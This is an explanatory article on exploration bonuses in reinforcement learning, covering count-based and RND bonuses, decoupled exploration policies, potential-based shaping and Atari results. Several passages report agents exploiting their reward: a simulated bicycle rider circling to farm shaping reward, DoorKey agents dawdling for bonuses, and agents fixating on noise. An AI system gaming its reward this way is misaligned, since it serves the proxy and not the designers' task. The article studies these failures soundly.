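# Exploration bonuses in reinforcement learning: how they distort the task an agent learns, and whether a separate exploration policy prevents it

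## What an exploration bonus is and why agents are given one

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn it reward. The reward is a number that the designers attach to outcomes they want, such as points in a video game or a correct answer to a mathematics problem. An agent can learn only from rewards it has received, and in many tasks an untrained agent receives almost none. A common remedy is an exploration bonus, which is extra reward for reaching states that are new or hard to predict, whether or not they are relevant to the task. Designers hope that an agent that sees more of its surroundings will find the task's own rewards. But the bonus also changes the quantity that the agent learns to maximize, and this causes most of the problems with exploration bonuses.

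### The basic terms in a five-cell corridor

Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, an overview of the field, explains the vocabulary using a vertical corridor of five cells. The agent starts in one of the three middle cells and moves up or down. An episode, or one run of the task, ends when the agent enters the cell at either end. The agent receives a reward of 1 for entering the bottom cell and no reward otherwise.

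Each cell is a state and each move is an action. A policy is a rule that picks an action in every state, or gives each action a probability. What the agent tries to maximize is the discounted return, the sum of all future rewards with later ones counting for less:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. The value function V(s) of a policy is the expected return if the agent starts in state s and follows that policy. Q(s, a) is the expected return if the agent first takes action a in state s and then follows the policy.

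The best policy in the corridor is to always move down. With γ = 0.9, the cell next to the goal has value 1, the cell above it 0.9 and the top starting cell 0.81. The values rise towards the goal, so an agent that knows them can find its way by always moving to the neighbouring cell with the higher value. With γ = 1, every cell would have value 1, and the agent could not use the values to tell which way to move.

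The agent has to learn these numbers, starting from a table of zeros. In Murphy's worked run, it wanders up and down during the first episode until it happens to step into the bottom cell. The table's value for moving down from the cell next to the goal then changes to 1. In the second episode the cell above that one gets its value of 0.9, and in the third the top cell gets 0.81. Value spreads backwards from the reward, so every entry stays at zero until the agent reaches the reward for the first time.

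### Why random action fails when reward is rare

This matters little in a short corridor, because random steps soon reach the end. Many agents explore with random steps, usually under a rule called ε-greedy exploration, in which the agent takes a random action with a small probability ε and otherwise takes the action that looks best so far. The rule fails when reward is sparse, meaning zero for almost every state and action.

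*Behaviour Suite for Reinforcement Learning* (Osband, Doron and colleagues, 2019) includes a test called DeepSea that isolates the difficulty. The agent starts in the top left corner of an N-by-N grid and drops one row per step, pressing one of two buttons to move left or right. The button that moves it right is set at random for each cell and stays the same across episodes. *Space-sampled Value Decay* (2026), which still uses the grid as a test, observes that this stops the agent from succeeding by pressing one button throughout. Each move right gives a reward of −0.01/N, and each move left gives 0. The episode ends after N steps, and an agent that moved right every time receives an additional reward of 1, for a total of 0.99.

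Exactly one sequence of N binary choices wins, so random play succeeds with probability 2^−N. That is one episode in 1,024 at N = 10, about one in a million at N = 20 and about one in a billion at N = 30.

The small costs make the prize even harder to find. Until the agent finds it, it has only ever lost reward by moving right, so an agent that learns from its experience drifts left. An ε-greedy agent with ε = 0.1 that has come to prefer left everywhere moves right only one time in twenty. Its chance of moving right ten times in a row is about one in ten trillion, far lower than if it moved at random.

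The grid is small. *ISL* (2019), which proposes its own exploration method, puts the best achievable figure at about N episodes, up to a constant factor, because there are only about N² combinations of state and action and each episode tries N of them. At N = 30, an agent needs at least sixty episodes to try both buttons in each of the thirty bottom cells. To get from a billion episodes down to near sixty, an agent must keep some record of what it has not yet tried and travel many steps to try it, which researchers call deep exploration. A bonus for rarely visited states is one way to get this behavior, and *Strategically Efficient Exploration in Competitive Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes DeepSea as a problem that such bonuses reliably solve.

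### The mixed objective

Two kinds of reward are now in play. The task reward measures what the designers want done. In DeepSea it consists of the prize and the small costs. The exploration bonus is extra reward that the learning system computes for itself and pays for novelty or surprise. Many papers call the first extrinsic and the second intrinsic reward. The standard method adds them up:

r = r_task + λ · r_bonus

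A single policy then learns to maximize the discounted return computed from r. This return is the mixed objective, and λ is the bonus weight. Schäfer, Christianos and colleagues (2022), in *Decoupled Reinforcement Learning to Stabilise Intrinsically-Motivated Exploration*, write the sum in this form. Caron, Hicks and Mavroudis (2025), in *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, allow the weight to shrink during training.

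Adding the bonus to the reward, instead of simply telling the agent to pick unfamiliar actions more often, lets the bonus spread backwards through the value function. It can then guide the agent over many steps, which a random deviation at a single step cannot do. Suppose that in a DeepSea grid with N = 30 the agent has reached the tenth cell of the winning diagonal once, and that with λ = 0.1 a second visit would earn a bonus of about 0.07. The penalties for the nine moves right that lead there total 0.003. As the agent learns, the cells on the way take on some of the bonus's value, just as the upper cells of the corridor took on 0.9 and 0.81, and moving right starts to look worthwhile nine steps in advance. Once the agent is back at the tenth cell, the unvisited eleventh is one move away.

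The weight λ has no natural value, because the designers choose the units of the task reward, while the bonus formula determines the units of the bonus. A λ that suits one task can therefore be far too large or too small for another.

### Counting visits

The simplest bonus counts how often the agent has been in a state:

r_bonus(s) = 1/√N(s)

Here N(s) is the number of visits to state s and is unrelated to the size of the DeepSea grid. The bonus is 1 on the first visit, a half on the fourth and a tenth on the hundredth.

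The bonus uses a square root because the uncertainty in an estimate shrinks with the inverse square root of the number of observations, as Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues (2016) explain in *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation*. This makes the bonus proportional to how unsure the agent should still be. They trace the bonus to an algorithm that Strehl and Littman published in 2008, which comes with a bound on how far the agent can fall short of the best policy. Some researchers have instead used 1/N(s), which fades faster. Bellemare and colleagues cite a 2009 result by Kolter and Ng that no bonus capped at a multiple of 1/N(s) can have the corresponding guarantee, because the agent explores too little.

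Counting works when the agent can keep a table of states, but it fails when the states are images, because an agent playing a video game hardly ever sees exactly the same screen twice. Nearly every count is then 0 or 1, so the bonus is nearly the same everywhere and doesn't guide the agent's exploration.

Bellemare and colleagues replaced the count with a pseudo-count. They trained a density model, a model that assigns each screen a probability according to how much it resembles the screens so far. Let ρ be the probability of a screen before the model trains on it and ρ′ the probability after it has trained on it once more. The pseudo-count is

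N̂(s) = ρ(1 − ρ′) / (ρ′ − ρ)

N̂ is small for a new screen, because one more look raises its probability a lot, and large for a familiar one, whose probability barely changes. For example, ρ = 0.02 and ρ′ = 0.0297 give a count of about 2, the same as an ordinary tally for a screen that had come up twice in a hundred observations.

One test of the idea used Freeway, an Atari game in which a chicken crosses a busy road. Although the cars stood in different places each time, the pseudo-count for reaching the far side was almost zero at the first crossing and stayed below the pseudo-count for the starting position throughout. By the end, the chicken had been at the start about 140,000 times and at the far side 1,285 times. The pseudo-counts were only a fraction of the true counts, but a bonus mainly needs them to show which states have been visited more often than others.

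### Prediction error and random network distillation

The other common kind of bonus is a neural network's error, which can be computed without counts. Neural networks tend to make smaller errors on inputs that resemble their training data, so if a network trains continually on whatever the agent sees, its error on a new observation roughly measures how unfamiliar that observation is.

An obvious approach is to reward the agent for its error in predicting the next observation from the current one and its action. Some events are random, so the error on them remains high however long the agent trains. The agent can therefore stay in front of a television showing static and collect the bonus indefinitely. Researchers call this the noisy TV problem.

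Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, avoided it by changing the question. Random network distillation, or RND, uses two networks. The target network f has random parameters that never change, and it turns each observation into a list of numbers. The predictor network f̂ trains on the agent's observations to reproduce those numbers. The bonus is the squared distance between the two outputs:

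r_bonus(s) = ‖f̂(s) − f(s)‖²

The target's output has no meaning in itself, but it is useful to predict because it is a fixed function of the observation, so the same input always has the same correct answer. The designers can also give the predictor an architecture able to represent that function. This removes errors caused by randomness in the target or by a predictor too limited to fit it, neither of which is related to novelty. The remaining error comes mostly from a lack of similar training data, which is what the bonus should measure, with some from imperfect optimization.

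A sufficiently good predictor might copy the target even on observations it had never seen, and the bonus would vanish before the agent had explored anything. Burda and colleagues tested for this with images of handwritten digits. They trained predictors on many zeros and a varying number of examples of one other digit, then measured the error on new examples of that digit. The error fell as the number of training examples of that digit rose, so the predictor did not generalize well enough to erase the novelty signal.

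The size of RND's prediction error differs between environments and shrinks during training, so Burda and colleagues divided the bonus by a running estimate of the standard deviation of the bonus returns. *Exploration and Anti-Exploration with Distributional Random Network Distillation* (2024) reports that at the start of training, when every state is equally new, RND can give quite different bonuses to different states because of the two networks' initial weights.

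### Learning from another policy's experience

So far, a single policy has acted, gathered experience and learned from it. These jobs can be separated, but whether this works well depends on the learning algorithm.

An on-policy algorithm learns about the policy that is choosing the actions, random detours included. An off-policy algorithm can learn about one policy from experience that another gathered. Murphy shows how small the difference can be. Suppose the agent takes action a in state s, receives reward r, lands in state s′ and will next take action a′. The on-policy algorithm SARSA moves its estimate of Q(s, a) towards

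r + γQ(s′, a′)

while the off-policy algorithm Q-learning moves it towards

r + γ max Q(s′, ·)

where the maximum runs over all actions available in s′.

In the corridor example, an agent that has already learned the values steps down from the middle cell into the one next to the goal, then goes back up because it is exploring. SARSA uses the value of going up, 0.81, so it moves its estimate for the first step towards 0.9 × 0.81, or about 0.73. Q-learning uses the value of the best available move, 1, and gets 0.9, so the exploratory move doesn't affect its estimate of the best policy's values. With a table of values and suitable learning rates, Q-learning converges on those values whatever policy gathers the data, provided that policy keeps trying every action in every state.

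A replay buffer stores past transitions, each consisting of a state, an action, a reward and the next state, and the algorithm trains on batches drawn from it at random. The agent can then use each transition many times, and a batch no longer consists of near-identical consecutive transitions. The stored data comes from older versions of the policy, so the method has to be off-policy. Strictly speaking, even a single update makes earlier data off-policy, as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Software Engineering* (2025) notes.

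On-policy methods can also use another policy's data if they correct for the mismatch. The usual correction multiplies each update by the learning policy's probability of taking the action, divided by the acting policy's probability of taking it. If these probabilities are 0.9 and 0.01, the update is multiplied by 90. Schäfer and colleagues point out that these weights can become extremely large or shrink towards zero when the two policies differ a lot.

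Q-learning needs no such weights, but it can diverge when a neural network replaces the table, because it then combines function approximation with off-policy data and estimates built on other estimates. Murphy gives a classic example with seven states. Every reward is zero, so the correct value of every state is zero, but the value estimates grow without limit when the acting policy picks one of two actions six times in seven and the policy under evaluation never picks it. Designers can partly remedy this, for example by computing the learning targets from a copy of the network that they update only occasionally.

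If the acting policy seldom visits the states the learning policy would visit, the data contains little about them, and their learned values are partly guesswork. This mismatch is called distribution shift, and no algorithm entirely removes the limit it places on learning.

With these tools, the policy that does the task can be trained without the exploration bonus. Schäfer and colleagues train an exploration policy to maximize the sum of the task reward and the bonus, while a separate task policy learns from the same experience using only the task reward. The second policy requires extra computation and has to learn from data that another policy collected. A single policy trained on the sum is simpler and can test what it learns by acting on it, but Caron and colleagues warn that a persistent bonus may pull it away from the best solution to the task.

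## Why the best policy for the summed reward can be a bad policy for the task

An agent trained on the mixed objective learns the best policy for the sum, and it can't tell from the sum which part the designers care about. How far that policy is from the best one for the task depends on how the bonus changes over time. If the bonus never fades, it changes which policy is best, and more training doesn't help. If it fades, the policy stays biased until the bonus is nearly gone, which can take most of a training run. The agent's objective also keeps changing, because the bonus for a given state changes during training.

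### Bonuses that never fade

Suppose an agent chooses between two slot machines, or arms. The first gives a task reward of 1 on every pull, and the agent has pulled it so often that its bonus has run out. The second gives no task reward but carries a permanent bonus of c, so each pull adds λc to the mixed objective. If λc is greater than 1, an agent that has learned the mixed objective perfectly will pull the second arm forever and earn no task reward. With λ = 10, a permanent bonus of 0.11 is enough to cause this.

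Noise can make a bonus permanent, as with the noisy television, and restarting the visit count in every episode has a similar effect. Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues (2024) tried such a bonus in *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation*. They used DoorKey, a small grid in which the agent must pick up a key, unlock a door and walk to a goal. The task reward is 1 for reaching the goal and 0 for everything else. The bonus for the nth visit to a cell within an episode is α/n, where α serves as the bonus weight.

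This agent can gain by procrastinating. If it waits t steps before moving on, discounting shrinks the goal's reward by 1 − γᵗ, but the agent collects more bonuses for the cell it is standing on. On its nth visit to the cell, waiting is the better choice whenever

1 − γᵗ < α/(n + 1) + αγ/(n + 2) + … + αγᵗ⁻¹/(n + t)

With γ = 0.995 and α = 0.02, each step of delay lowers the discounted task reward by about 0.005. In a cell the agent has just entered, the first idle step earns a bonus of 0.01 and the second about 0.0067, so the agent does better to stay idle for two steps. With γ = 0.99 and α = 0.005, a step of delay lowers the discounted task reward by 0.01 and earns a bonus of 0.0025, so the agent does better to keep moving.

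The trained agents behaved accordingly. In the second setting, they took about 37 steps to reach the goal, compared with 36 for agents without a bonus. In the first, they took about 60, although the best agents in that setting took 36. With γ = 0.995, agents needed the bonus to learn the task, even though it then kept them from doing the task efficiently. Without the bonus, they hardly ever reached the goal within the limit of 640 steps.

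### Bonuses that fade slowly

Now give the agent 1,000 worthless arms besides the good one, and let the bonus for each be λ/√N after N pulls. The agent always pulls the arm with the highest sum of task reward and bonus. It cycles through the worthless arms as long as λ/√N is more than the 1 it could get from the good arm, which is until N reaches λ². With λ = 10, it pulls each worthless arm about 100 times. That makes about 100,000 pulls, each of which gives up a task reward of 1. The loss is proportional to λ², so doubling λ would quadruple it.

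The agent eventually settles on the good arm, but many training runs stop before the agent reaches a comparable stage. Whitney, Bloesch and colleagues (2021), in *Decoupled Exploration and Exploitation Policies for Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, started agents in a 40-by-40 grid with 20 episodes of data from a skilled policy, which was enough to show them where the goal was. An agent without a bonus quickly learned the best route, while one trained on the mixed objective kept exploring.

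A bonus that fades faster would reduce the loss. With λ/N in place of λ/√N, the agent would stop pulling each worthless arm after 10 pulls and lose only 10,000. But the theory of exploration supports bonuses that are larger and fade more slowly than those used in practice.

Strehl and Littman (2008), in *An analysis of model-based Interval Estimation for Markov Decision Processes*, studied an algorithm that adds β/√n to the reward for each action, where n counts how often the agent has taken that action in that state. They proved that, with high probability, the agent falls more than a chosen margin short of the best policy on only a limited number of steps, and that this number grows no faster than a polynomial in the size of the task. The proof requires optimism. The agent's estimate for every action has to be at least as high as the true value, so that it never writes off a good action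 after a few bad results. For task rewards between 0 and 1, Strehl and Littman ensure this by setting

β = (1/(1 − γ)) · √(ln(2SAm/δ) / 2)

Here S and A are the numbers of states and actions, δ is the acceptable probability of failure, and m is the largest number of visits to each state-action pair that the algorithm uses. With 100 states, four actions, γ = 0.99, δ = 0.05 and m = 10 billion, β is about 400. Because β depends on m only through a logarithm, reducing m to 1,000 would still leave β at about 290. With β at 400, the agent must take an action about 160,000 times in the same state before the bonus falls to 1, the largest reward the task can give in a single step. By comparison, a weight of 0.02 was enough to make agents dawdle in DoorKey.

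The need for slow decay extends beyond this one proof. *Near-Bayesian Exploration in Polynomial Time* (Kolter and Ng, 2009) shows that for any bonus capped at β/nᵖ, with p greater than ½, there is a task in which the agent has a probability above 0.15 of remaining worse than the best policy by some fixed amount for an unlimited number of steps. The result covers all bonuses that fade faster than 1/√n, including 1/n.

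Their proof uses two arms, one with a known fixed payoff and one with a random payoff that is slightly better on average. Suppose the fixed arm pays 0.5 and the random arm pays 1 with probability 0.55. The random arm wins 11 times or fewer in its first 25 pulls nearly one time in five. With 11 wins, its average is 0.44, and a bonus of 1/n raises that to only 0.48, so the agent switches to the fixed arm. It never returns, because from then on neither estimate changes. A bonus of 1/√n adds 0.2 instead, so the agent keeps pulling the random arm and its average has time to rise toward 0.55. The slow decay that wastes 100,000 pulls on worthless arms also keeps an agent from abandoning a good arm after a bad start.

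Kolter and Ng nevertheless recommend a bonus of β/(1 + n), because they measure success differently. They compare their agent with one that acts optimally given certain initial beliefs about the task and a limited number of steps ahead. Such an optimal agent stops exploring when new information can no longer increase its reward within those steps, and it may never find the best policy. Kolter and Ng prove that an agent using their bonus comes close to this standard on all but a polynomial number of steps.

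Practitioners mostly want good behavior soon, but the theoretical conditions guarantee near-optimal behavior only after a long period of exploration. *Bounded Optimal Exploration in MDP* (2016) relaxes the conditions for this reason. Whitney and colleagues also observe that bonuses in practice are smaller than the theory requires. A bonus that small loses the guarantee, and it still biases the policy for as long as it lasts.

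### Bonuses that are out of date

Standard reinforcement learning algorithms assume that the same action in the same state always gives the same reward on average. A novelty bonus breaks this assumption because it shrinks as the agent collects it. Whitney and colleagues explain that if the policy changes only at the end of each episode, the agent goes to the state it has identified as most novel and stays there for the rest of the episode, long after the novelty has worn off.

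A replay buffer worsens the problem if it stores each bonus at the value it had when the agent earned it, as is usual. Suppose the agent has visited a state 100 times with a bonus of 1/√N. The stored bonuses run from 1 down to 0.1 and average about 0.19, so a learner that samples them evenly credits the state with almost twice its current bonus. Recomputing the bonus each time the learner uses a transition avoids this, even with a single policy. But unlike the task reward for a stored transition, the recomputed bonus still falls throughout training, so a policy for the mixed objective must keep relearning its values.

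### The same data without the bonus

Decoupling, which means giving the task objective and the exploration objective to different policies, solves all three problems for the task policy. In the 1,001-arm example, a second learner could train on the same record of pulls but count only the task reward. Once the record contains a pull of each arm, this learner picks the arm that paid 1, because the others paid nothing. If training stops after 50,000 pulls, the bonus on each worthless arm is still about 1.4, so the mixed policy would keep pulling worthless arms if the designers deployed it, while the task policy would earn 1 on every pull. A permanent bonus on some other arm wouldn't change the task policy's choice either.

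But the agent that gathered the data gave up 50,000 in task reward, and the second learner cannot get it back. Decoupling protects the learned policy but does not reduce the losses from exploring. In a simulator, the loss is computing time, which designers may be happy to accept. For a robot that can break, or a system already serving customers, these losses may be the larger part of the problem.

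Strehl and Littman count the mistakes a learner makes while it learns. They note that where exploring and acting are clearly separate, a different measure is appropriate, such as whether the algorithm ends up with a near-optimal policy. The example is also easy for the second learner, because every arm gives a fixed reward and one pull of each is enough to find the best one. If rewards are random, or come only after a long sequence of actions, the task policy depends much more on what the explorer recorded.

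### Bonuses that cancel out

A second policy would be unnecessary if designers could build the bonus so that the sum always had the same best policy as the task. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of extra reward with this property, now called potential-based shaping. The designers choose a function Φ, the potential, which assigns a number to each state. For a move from s to s′ the agent receives

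F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Over an episode that runs from s₀ to s_N, the discounted total of these rewards is

(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + γ²(γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)) + … = γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀)

Every potential between the first and last appears once with a plus and once with a minus, at the same discount, so they cancel. Φ(s₀) is fixed before the agent acts. The other remaining term shrinks to zero if the task goes on forever and the potential is bounded, and in an episodic task the designers can set the potential to zero at the end of each episode. The shaping then adds −Φ(s₀) to the return whatever the agent does, so it can't change which policy is best.

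In the five-cell corridor, suppose the designers use the true values 0.81, 0.9 and 1 as the potentials of the three middle cells. Moving down from the top one earns 0.9 × 0.9 − 0.81 = 0. Moving up from the middle one earns 0.9 × 0.81 − 0.9, or about −0.17. The agent learns immediately that it has taken a wrong turn, without first reaching the goal. Designers who knew the true values would not need to train an agent, so in practice they use rough guesses such as the distance to the goal.

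The cancellation also prevents a well-known failure. Forbes and colleagues describe a simulated bicycle rider from 1998 that earned extra reward for moving towards its goal and learned to ride in small circles, collecting the reward on each lap. With potential-based shaping, a loop earns no net extra reward. Ng and colleagues also proved that any added reward that is neither potential-based nor a rescaling of the task reward may make a policy that is worse for the task the best one for the summed reward, unless the designers know more about the task.

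Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proved that a Q-learning agent with potential-based shaping rewards makes the same updates as one without them whose initial Q-values are higher by Φ(s). Under the usual rules for picking actions, the two behave identically. A fixed potential therefore amounts to an initial guess about which states are good. An optimistic guess can help exploration a great deal, but a fixed potential cannot adjust to what the agent has and hasn't seen.

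Exploration bonuses depend on the agent's history, which puts them outside the original theorem. *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Gupta and Villalobos-Arias, 2024) extends the theorem to potentials that depend on anything, provided that what remains after the cancellation doesn't depend on the agent's current action. Its method adds the bonus as usual until the last step of the episode, then subtracts all of it, scaled up to offset the discounting. With γ = 0.99, a bonus of 1 on the first step of a 100-step episode becomes a penalty of 2.7 on the last. The DoorKey paper generalizes this by subtracting each bonus D steps later, or at the end of the episode if that comes sooner.

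The proof requires that episodes end and that the bonus at each step not depend on the agent's later actions. RND and prediction-error bonuses meet the second condition, but empowerment bonuses, which reward the agent for reaching states where its actions strongly influence what happens next, generally don't.

In the method of Forbes and colleagues, a later penalty cancels the whole bonus, so an agent that had learned to predict both would ignore the bonus. The method relies on the agent learning about the bonus first. Early in training the agent follows the bonus, and only later does it learn about the penalty. The delay before the penalty therefore has to be long enough for the bonus to influence the agent's behavior, but short enough for the agent to learn about the penalty before training ends.

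The DoorKey results show how delicate this is. The table gives the average number of steps per episode at the end of training. Around 36 is good, and figures near 640 mean the agent never learned the task. "Centered" means the method first subtracts the average bonus from each bonus, so that the agent doesn't learn to treat the end of every episode as bad.

| Bonus | α = 0.005, γ = 0.99 | α = 0.02, γ = 0.995 | α = 0.025, γ = 0.995 |
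|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.9 | 634.8 | 634.8 |
| Plain | 37.3 | 60.5 | 62.0 |
| Repaid at the end | 37.1 | 635.9 | 634.7 |
| Repaid at the end, centered | 36.4 | 51.8 | 51.2 |
| Repaid after 10 steps | 37.4 | 37.6 | 37.6 |
| Repaid after 10 steps, centered | 36.8 | 37.1 | 38.0 |
| Repaid after 1 step | 36.2 | 634.5 | 35.7 |
| Repaid after 1 step, centered | 36.9 | 36.3 | 37.5 |

A delay of ten steps removed almost all of the dawdling. Repayment at the end left much of it in place or stopped the agent from learning at all. The same theorem covers both, but it is about which policy is best and does not guarantee that the agent will have learned that policy after 10 million steps.

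The approach failed in a harder environment. Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping*, compared it with plain RND on Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which agents seldom score without a bonus. Agents whose bonus was offset by a penalty at the end of the episode never scored a point. Episodes in this game can be very long, and the penalty grows exponentially with their length. With γ = 0.99, a bonus of 1 at the start of a 1,000-step episode would lead to a penalty of about 23,000. Applying the penalty after a single step, the best delay the researchers found, kept it small, but these agents still scored significantly less than agents with plain RND.

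Forbes and colleagues then proposed ADOPS, which adjusts a bonus only when the bonus would change whether an action looks worse than the current policy. The agent keeps separate estimates of future task reward and future bonus. If an action is worse than the current policy by task reward but the bonus would make it look at least as good, ADOPS lowers the bonus just enough that the action still looks worse. If an action is no worse by task reward but the bonus would make it look worse, ADOPS raises the bonus. The method doesn't require episodes to end, and the agent can go on collecting bonuses indefinitely.

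All three versions of ADOPS scored higher on average than plain RND over 20 runs each, but only the version that starts with the plain bonus and phases in the correction did so by a statistically significant margin (p = 0.038). The correction is phased in because it depends on good estimates of future task reward, which an agent that has barely scored doesn't have. ADOPS is the most promising way to make a mixed objective harmless, but it works by estimating future task reward separately from the bonus, which is a good part of what decoupling does.

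### Turning the bonus down on a schedule

A simpler response is to shrink the bonus weight to zero before training ends. The agent then optimizes only the task objective, and any remaining bias has time to wear off. However, the schedule is hard to choose because designers seldom know in advance how much exploration a task needs.

In the example with 1,000 worthless arms, suppose λ falls linearly from 10 to 0 over 100,000 pulls. The agent then settles on the known arm after about 38,000 pulls instead of 100,000. If λ falls to 0 over 10,000 pulls, it settles after about 7,300. But suppose one of the 1,000 arms pays 200 on one pull in a hundred, so that its average reward is twice the known arm's. With a constant λ, the agent tries that arm up to about 100 times before settling, which gives it a 63% chance of finding the prize. The slower schedule cuts this chance to about 32% and the faster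 one to about 7%. If the agent hasn't found the prize before it settles, it never tries that arm again.

Forbes and colleagues also tested a schedule in Montezuma's Revenge, using PIES, a 2022 method by Behboudian and colleagues. The bonus's weight started at 1 and fell steadily to 0 at the halfway point of training. The agents did well at first, but their scores dropped sharply as the bonus approached zero. The scores never recovered, even though the agents spent the second half of training on only the reward that the designers cared about.

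PIES probably started well because the standard weight of 1 was too high for this game. In its early phase, PIES is just RND with a smaller weight, and a version of ADOPS that started from half the usual weight learned faster than the others. A better-tuned RND might therefore have been harder to beat.

In other methods, the bonus or its weight changes during training without a fixed schedule. Caron and colleagues prove that bonuses based on information gain, meaning how much an observation reduces the agent's uncertainty about how its environment works, fall to zero once the agent is sufficiently certain. This solves the problem of noise, but the worthless arms in the example had no noise and still took 100,000 pulls. EIPO adjusts the weight by treating the problem as constrained optimization. With a separate task policy, designers can leave the bonus on for as long as exploration seems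 worthwhile, since they don't have to turn it off to get an unbiased policy.

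## A curious agent on Atari games: where the bonus helped and where it hurt

The earlier examples were small enough to solve by hand, but nobody knows the best policy for most Atari games, so the evidence about exploration bonuses there consists of agents' scores and visible behavior. The main results date from 2018 to 2021. In one famously difficult game, a bonus raised agents' scores above the average human player's. Across all the games, bonuses lowered scores about as often as they raised them, and it is still unclear how much of the reduction came from a biased objective.

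### One policy with two value estimates

The difficult game is Montezuma's Revenge. Its first level has 24 rooms with locked doors and deadly obstacles, and even a perfect player goes hundreds of steps between some rewards. Burda and colleagues ran most of their tests of RND on it.

Their agent has a single policy, which they trained with PPO, a widely used on-policy algorithm. The agent also keeps two value estimates for each screen, V_E for future task reward and V_I for future bonus. A return is a sum of rewards, so the agent can simply add them:

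V = V_E + V_I

After each batch of play, the algorithm works out how much better each action turned out than the value estimates had predicted, once for the task reward and once for the bonus. It then adds the two results, counting the task result double, and makes actions with a high total more likely. The RND agent therefore still pursues a mixed objective, with the bonus weighted half as much as the task reward, even though it estimates their values separately.

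The separate estimates allow the two rewards to have different discount factors. Burda and colleagues used 0.999 for the task reward and 0.99 for the bonus. A task reward 500 steps away keeps 61% of its value, while a bonus that far away keeps less than 1%. Raising the task discount factor from 0.99 to 0.999 greatly improved scores, but raising the bonus discount factor as well made them worse.

The two rewards are also handled differently at "game over", where the task return stops but the bonus return continues into the next game. Burda and colleagues give the example of a player trying a risky maneuver to reach what may be a secret room. If the bonus return stopped at game over, a player who failed would lose all future novelty, and an agent trained that way might become too cautious. Failing actually sets the player back only by the time it takes to return to the same spot. The task return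 can't safely continue in the same way, because an agent could then collect an easy reward near the start, die on purpose and repeat this forever.

Agents whose bonus return continued past game over found more rooms than agents whose bonus return stopped there, but their average scores were about the same. When both returns stopped at game over, agents with two value estimates did no better than agents with one, which the researchers had not expected.

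### The scores, and what the agent did afterwards

Burda and colleagues compared RND with the same PPO agent without a bonus, and with an agent whose bonus was the error in predicting the next observation ("dynamics bonus" in the table). The table shows average scores at the end of training.

| Game | RND | No bonus | Dynamics bonus | Best earlier agent | Average human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
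| Montezuma's Revenge | 8,152 | 2,497 | 400 | 3,700 | 4,753 |
| Venture | 1,859 | 0 | 1,712 | 1,813 | 1,188 |
| Private Eye | 8,666 | 105 | 33 | 15,806 | 69,571 |
| Gravitar | 3,906 | 3,426 | 3,371 | 2,209 | 3,351 |
| Solaris | 3,282 | 3,387 | 3,246 | 12,380 | 12,327 |
| Pitfall! | −3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6,464 |

The pseudo-count agent of Bellemare and colleagues held the earlier record of 3,700 on Montezuma's Revenge, and one of its runs reached 6,600 points within 100 million frames. The RND agents trained for 1.97 billion frames, about twenty times as many, so the table doesn't compare the two bonuses on equal terms. With more training, on 1,024 parallel copies of the game for a total of 16 billion frames, RND's average score rose to 10,070. One smaller run visited all 24 rooms, passed the first level once and scored 17,500 in its best game.

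The comparison with plain PPO is fairer. In it, the RND bonus clearly helped in Montezuma's Revenge, Venture and Private Eye, and made little or no difference in the other three games.

Burda and colleagues also trained agents on the bonus alone, without rewarding them for points. In Montezuma's Revenge these agents consistently found more than half the rooms, and in the best setting four runs out of five reached 6,700 points in at least one game. They did not keep scoring at that level. Picking up keys earns points, and an agent needs keys to reach new rooms, so the bonus at first leads it to score. Once picking up a key has become routine, the bonus gives the agent no reason to do it again.

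Once an agent trained on both rewards had collected all the task reward it could reliably get, it often began interacting with dangerous objects. It jumped back and forth over a rolling skull, stepped in between laser gates, and got on and off disappearing bridges. Burda and colleagues suggest that these moments stay novel for longer than safe ones because they are hard to survive and therefore rare in the agent's experience.

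We would expect this behavior from a mixed objective. When the agent sees no more task reward ahead, V_E is close to zero whatever it does, so even a tiny bonus determines which action it chooses. Dying also loses it little, since the bonus return continues into the next game. In a video game, the habit of seeking narrow escapes may not lower the score at all, because the agent has already collected the points it knows about. But the habit could still stop the agent from finding more points, and it would be expensive in a robot.

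A larger bonus would make this behavior more likely, but in another part of the game the bonus was too small. The first level has six doors but only four keys, and each key opens one door. To open the last two doors, the agent must save two keys by leaving two easier doors shut, even though opening them would earn points immediately. The bonus for saving the keys did not outweigh those points, and the agent found this strategy only occasionally, by luck.

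### The noisy television

In Montezuma's Revenge, the agent with the dynamics bonus scored 400 points, compared with 8,152 for RND, and did even worse than an agent with no bonus. The noisy television problem caused this poor performance.

Suppose a lamp is randomly on or off at each step, recorded as 1 or 0. The best prediction is 0.5, which has a squared error of 0.25 at every step, however long the model trains. With a bonus weight of 0.01, the agent receives a bonus of 0.0025 for each step it watches the lamp. Now suppose a goal k steps away gives a task reward of 1, with γ = 0.99. The goal's discounted value is 0.99ᵏ, and each step of delay reduces it by 1%. If the goal is more than about 138 steps away, this reduction is smaller than the lamp's bonus, so an agent that maximizes the sum of bonus and task reward keeps watching the lamp.

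In Montezuma's Revenge, the randomness came from the test set-up. To stop agents from memorizing fixed sequences of moves, the researchers made the game ignore the agent's chosen action a quarter of the time and repeat the previous one. An agent at the edge of a room therefore couldn't know whether its next step would take it into the next room. The agent with the dynamics bonus ended up going back and forth between two rooms, where its predictions kept failing.

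Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, built a literal version of the television. Their agent moved through a three-dimensional maze of nine rooms and received a task reward of 1 for reaching the room farthest from its start. It never found the goal without a bonus, but typically learned to reach it every time with one. The researchers then put a television in the maze and gave the agent an extra action that switched the television to a random channel. Learning slowed drastically, although some agents learned to reach the goal consistently after much longer training.

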